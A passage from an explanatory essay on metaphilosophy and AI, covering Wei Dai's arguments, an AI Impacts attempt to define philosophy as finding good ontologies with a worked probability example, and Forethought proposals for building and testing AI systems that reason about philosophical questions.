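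Even if people can't yet explain philosophical reasoning, perhaps a program could imitate it. Dai divides this reasoning into proposing ideas, evaluating them, and gradually changing how one does both. A program might learn the second part from examples of how people judge arguments. The other two are harder because there are few examples of important new ideas, and nobody can directly observe the changes in a philosopher's mind. A commenter suggested building increasingly good models of philosophical reasoning and checking whether the models agree with one another and with people. Dai answered that they might all fail on some class of problems that nobody would know to test because nobody has thought of it yet.

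Williamson regards philosophy as a science that differs from physics or mathematics no more than they differ from each other. If he is right, philosophy may not need a separate theory of its method. Dai replies that mathematics has axiomatic set theory and natural science has Solomonoff's formula, and he challenges Williamson's supporters to produce anything comparable for philosophy. The challenge is fair, but the contrast is smaller than Dai's reply suggests. Someone must still choose a language for Solomonoff's formula and accept the axioms of set theory, so neither field has fully formalised the judgement on which it relies.

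In 2023 Dai wrote that he was unsure how hard the problem was, but was not making much progress on it alone. He has since said that a breakthrough that would convince everyone is unlikely but perhaps worth attempting, partly because fewer people have attempted one in metaphilosophy than in ethics. He also allows that there may be no general method that solves every problem given enough time, but thinks people could still try to understand the method they actually use.

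One of Dai's readers went further and suggested that there may be no correct way to do philosophy, just as there may be no correct preferences. Dai called this "definitely a possibility" and wished that more people would study it. The reader proposed judging philosophy by whether it makes people more capable of doing things such as founding a company or building an institution, because long chains of abstract reasoning tend to go wrong without such tests. But people who disagree about Newcomb's problem could all run successful companies. Another reader pointed out that the question would become more pressing if there were no right answers. People would then have to decide which ways of reasoning they endorse before handing decisions to machines, since the machines could not discover this for them.

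### An operational definition

Dai defines philosophy by its lack of a method that people can state. AI Impacts' *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* tries to describe philosophers' work precisely enough to test whether they have succeeded. It identifies philosophical reasoning with finding an *ontology*, a set of concepts that divides part of the world into pieces people can study separately. For example, chemists can study molecules and reactions while mostly ignoring economics.

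The essay makes this exact with probability. Let $L_1, \dots, L_n$ be detailed facts and $H$ a more general one. $H$ is a good concept for them if, once we know $H$, the detailed facts tell us almost nothing further about one another:

$$P(L_1, \dots, L_n \mid H) \approx P(L_1 \mid H) \times \dots \times P(L_n \mid H).$$

Suppose it rains on half of all days. On rainy days the streets are wet with probability 0.9 and people have umbrellas up with probability 0.8. On dry days the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.2, and on days of either kind the two facts are independent. Over all days, each has a probability of 0.5, so if they were unrelated they would occur together on 25% of days. In fact they occur together on

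$$0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.37$$

of them. Rain accounts for the whole connection, and this makes it a useful concept for thinking about streets and umbrellas.

The definition also explains why some concepts fail. Chemists once held that burning things release a substance called phlogiston. Metals gain weight when they burn, which implied that phlogiston had negative weight, but other materials seemed to show that its weight was positive, so the concept did not work across the whole domain. On this account, philosophers differ from other scientists in looking for concepts that divide up the world as a whole, and a new field splits off when they succeed. The essay treats wisdom separately, as skill in predicting what will happen to someone who relies on a given rule of thumb.

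This definition is much more precise than anything in Dai's essays, and it fits the history of physics and psychology fairly well. It helps less with choosing a standard of reasoning. Someone has to select the detailed facts first, and the essay doesn't explain how. The test also assumes a probability function, so it can't justify probability theory. Savage and Buchak could agree on every concept needed to describe the Allais gambles and still disagree about which gamble to take. Finding the right concepts might dissolve some such disputes, but the definition gives no reason to think it would dissolve them all.

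### Testing ways of reasoning

In 2026 Dai discussed the argument with Fin Moorhouse in an interview for Forethought, a research organisation. They considered whether people need to solve metaphilosophy before they can trust AI systems with crucial questions about the long-run future, and whether these systems' ability in philosophy will inevitably lag behind their ability in mathematics and science. They also discussed whether a good future requires philosophers to converge on the same answers, or whether well-designed institutions would be enough.

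The pseudonymous writer Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful in *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for the same organisation, and puts the chance that people could in principle build AI systems that find the right answers to important moral questions at perhaps 60%. Evolution did not select people for philosophical knowledge, but they seem to have some, for instance that the universe did not begin five minutes ago with the appearance of age. Whatever made this possible for people might also work for machines.

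In one of the post's proposals, philosophers would judge how well AI systems reason and so help to produce systems slightly better than themselves. Each generation of systems would then judge the next. This assumes that good philosophy is easier to recognise than to produce. Löb's theorem does not rule out the plan, since no judge has to *prove* that its successor is reliable, but errors could accumulate. If each of 20 rounds had an independent 5% chance of an error that later rounds did not correct, the chance of avoiding such an error in every round would be $0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$. In another Forethought conversation, Moorhouse doubted that repeated self-evaluation works as well as it would need to.

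Bentham's Bulldog finds more promising Carl Shulman's proposal to build several AI systems that reason in different ways, for example by giving more or less weight to intuitions or to simplicity. People would test the systems on questions in mathematics, science and forecasting whose answers can be checked, then put philosophical questions to those that did best. This would be a good way to eliminate bad reasoners, such as a system that expected the future to be the opposite of the past. But a system that accepted causal decision theory and one that accepted evidential decision theory could prove the same theorems and make the same forecasts. They would then score equally on the tests but give different advice about Newcomb's problem.

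Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that the best ways of reasoning may differ between the two kinds of question, and that getting ethics right may depend on having the right intuitions. Bentham's Bulldog recommends trusting answers that very different approaches agree on. Agreement is better evidence when the approaches are more independent, but systems that all learned from human writing would probably share many human intuitions, as the post acknowledges. Someone would have to judge how much of their agreement comes from those shared intuitions.
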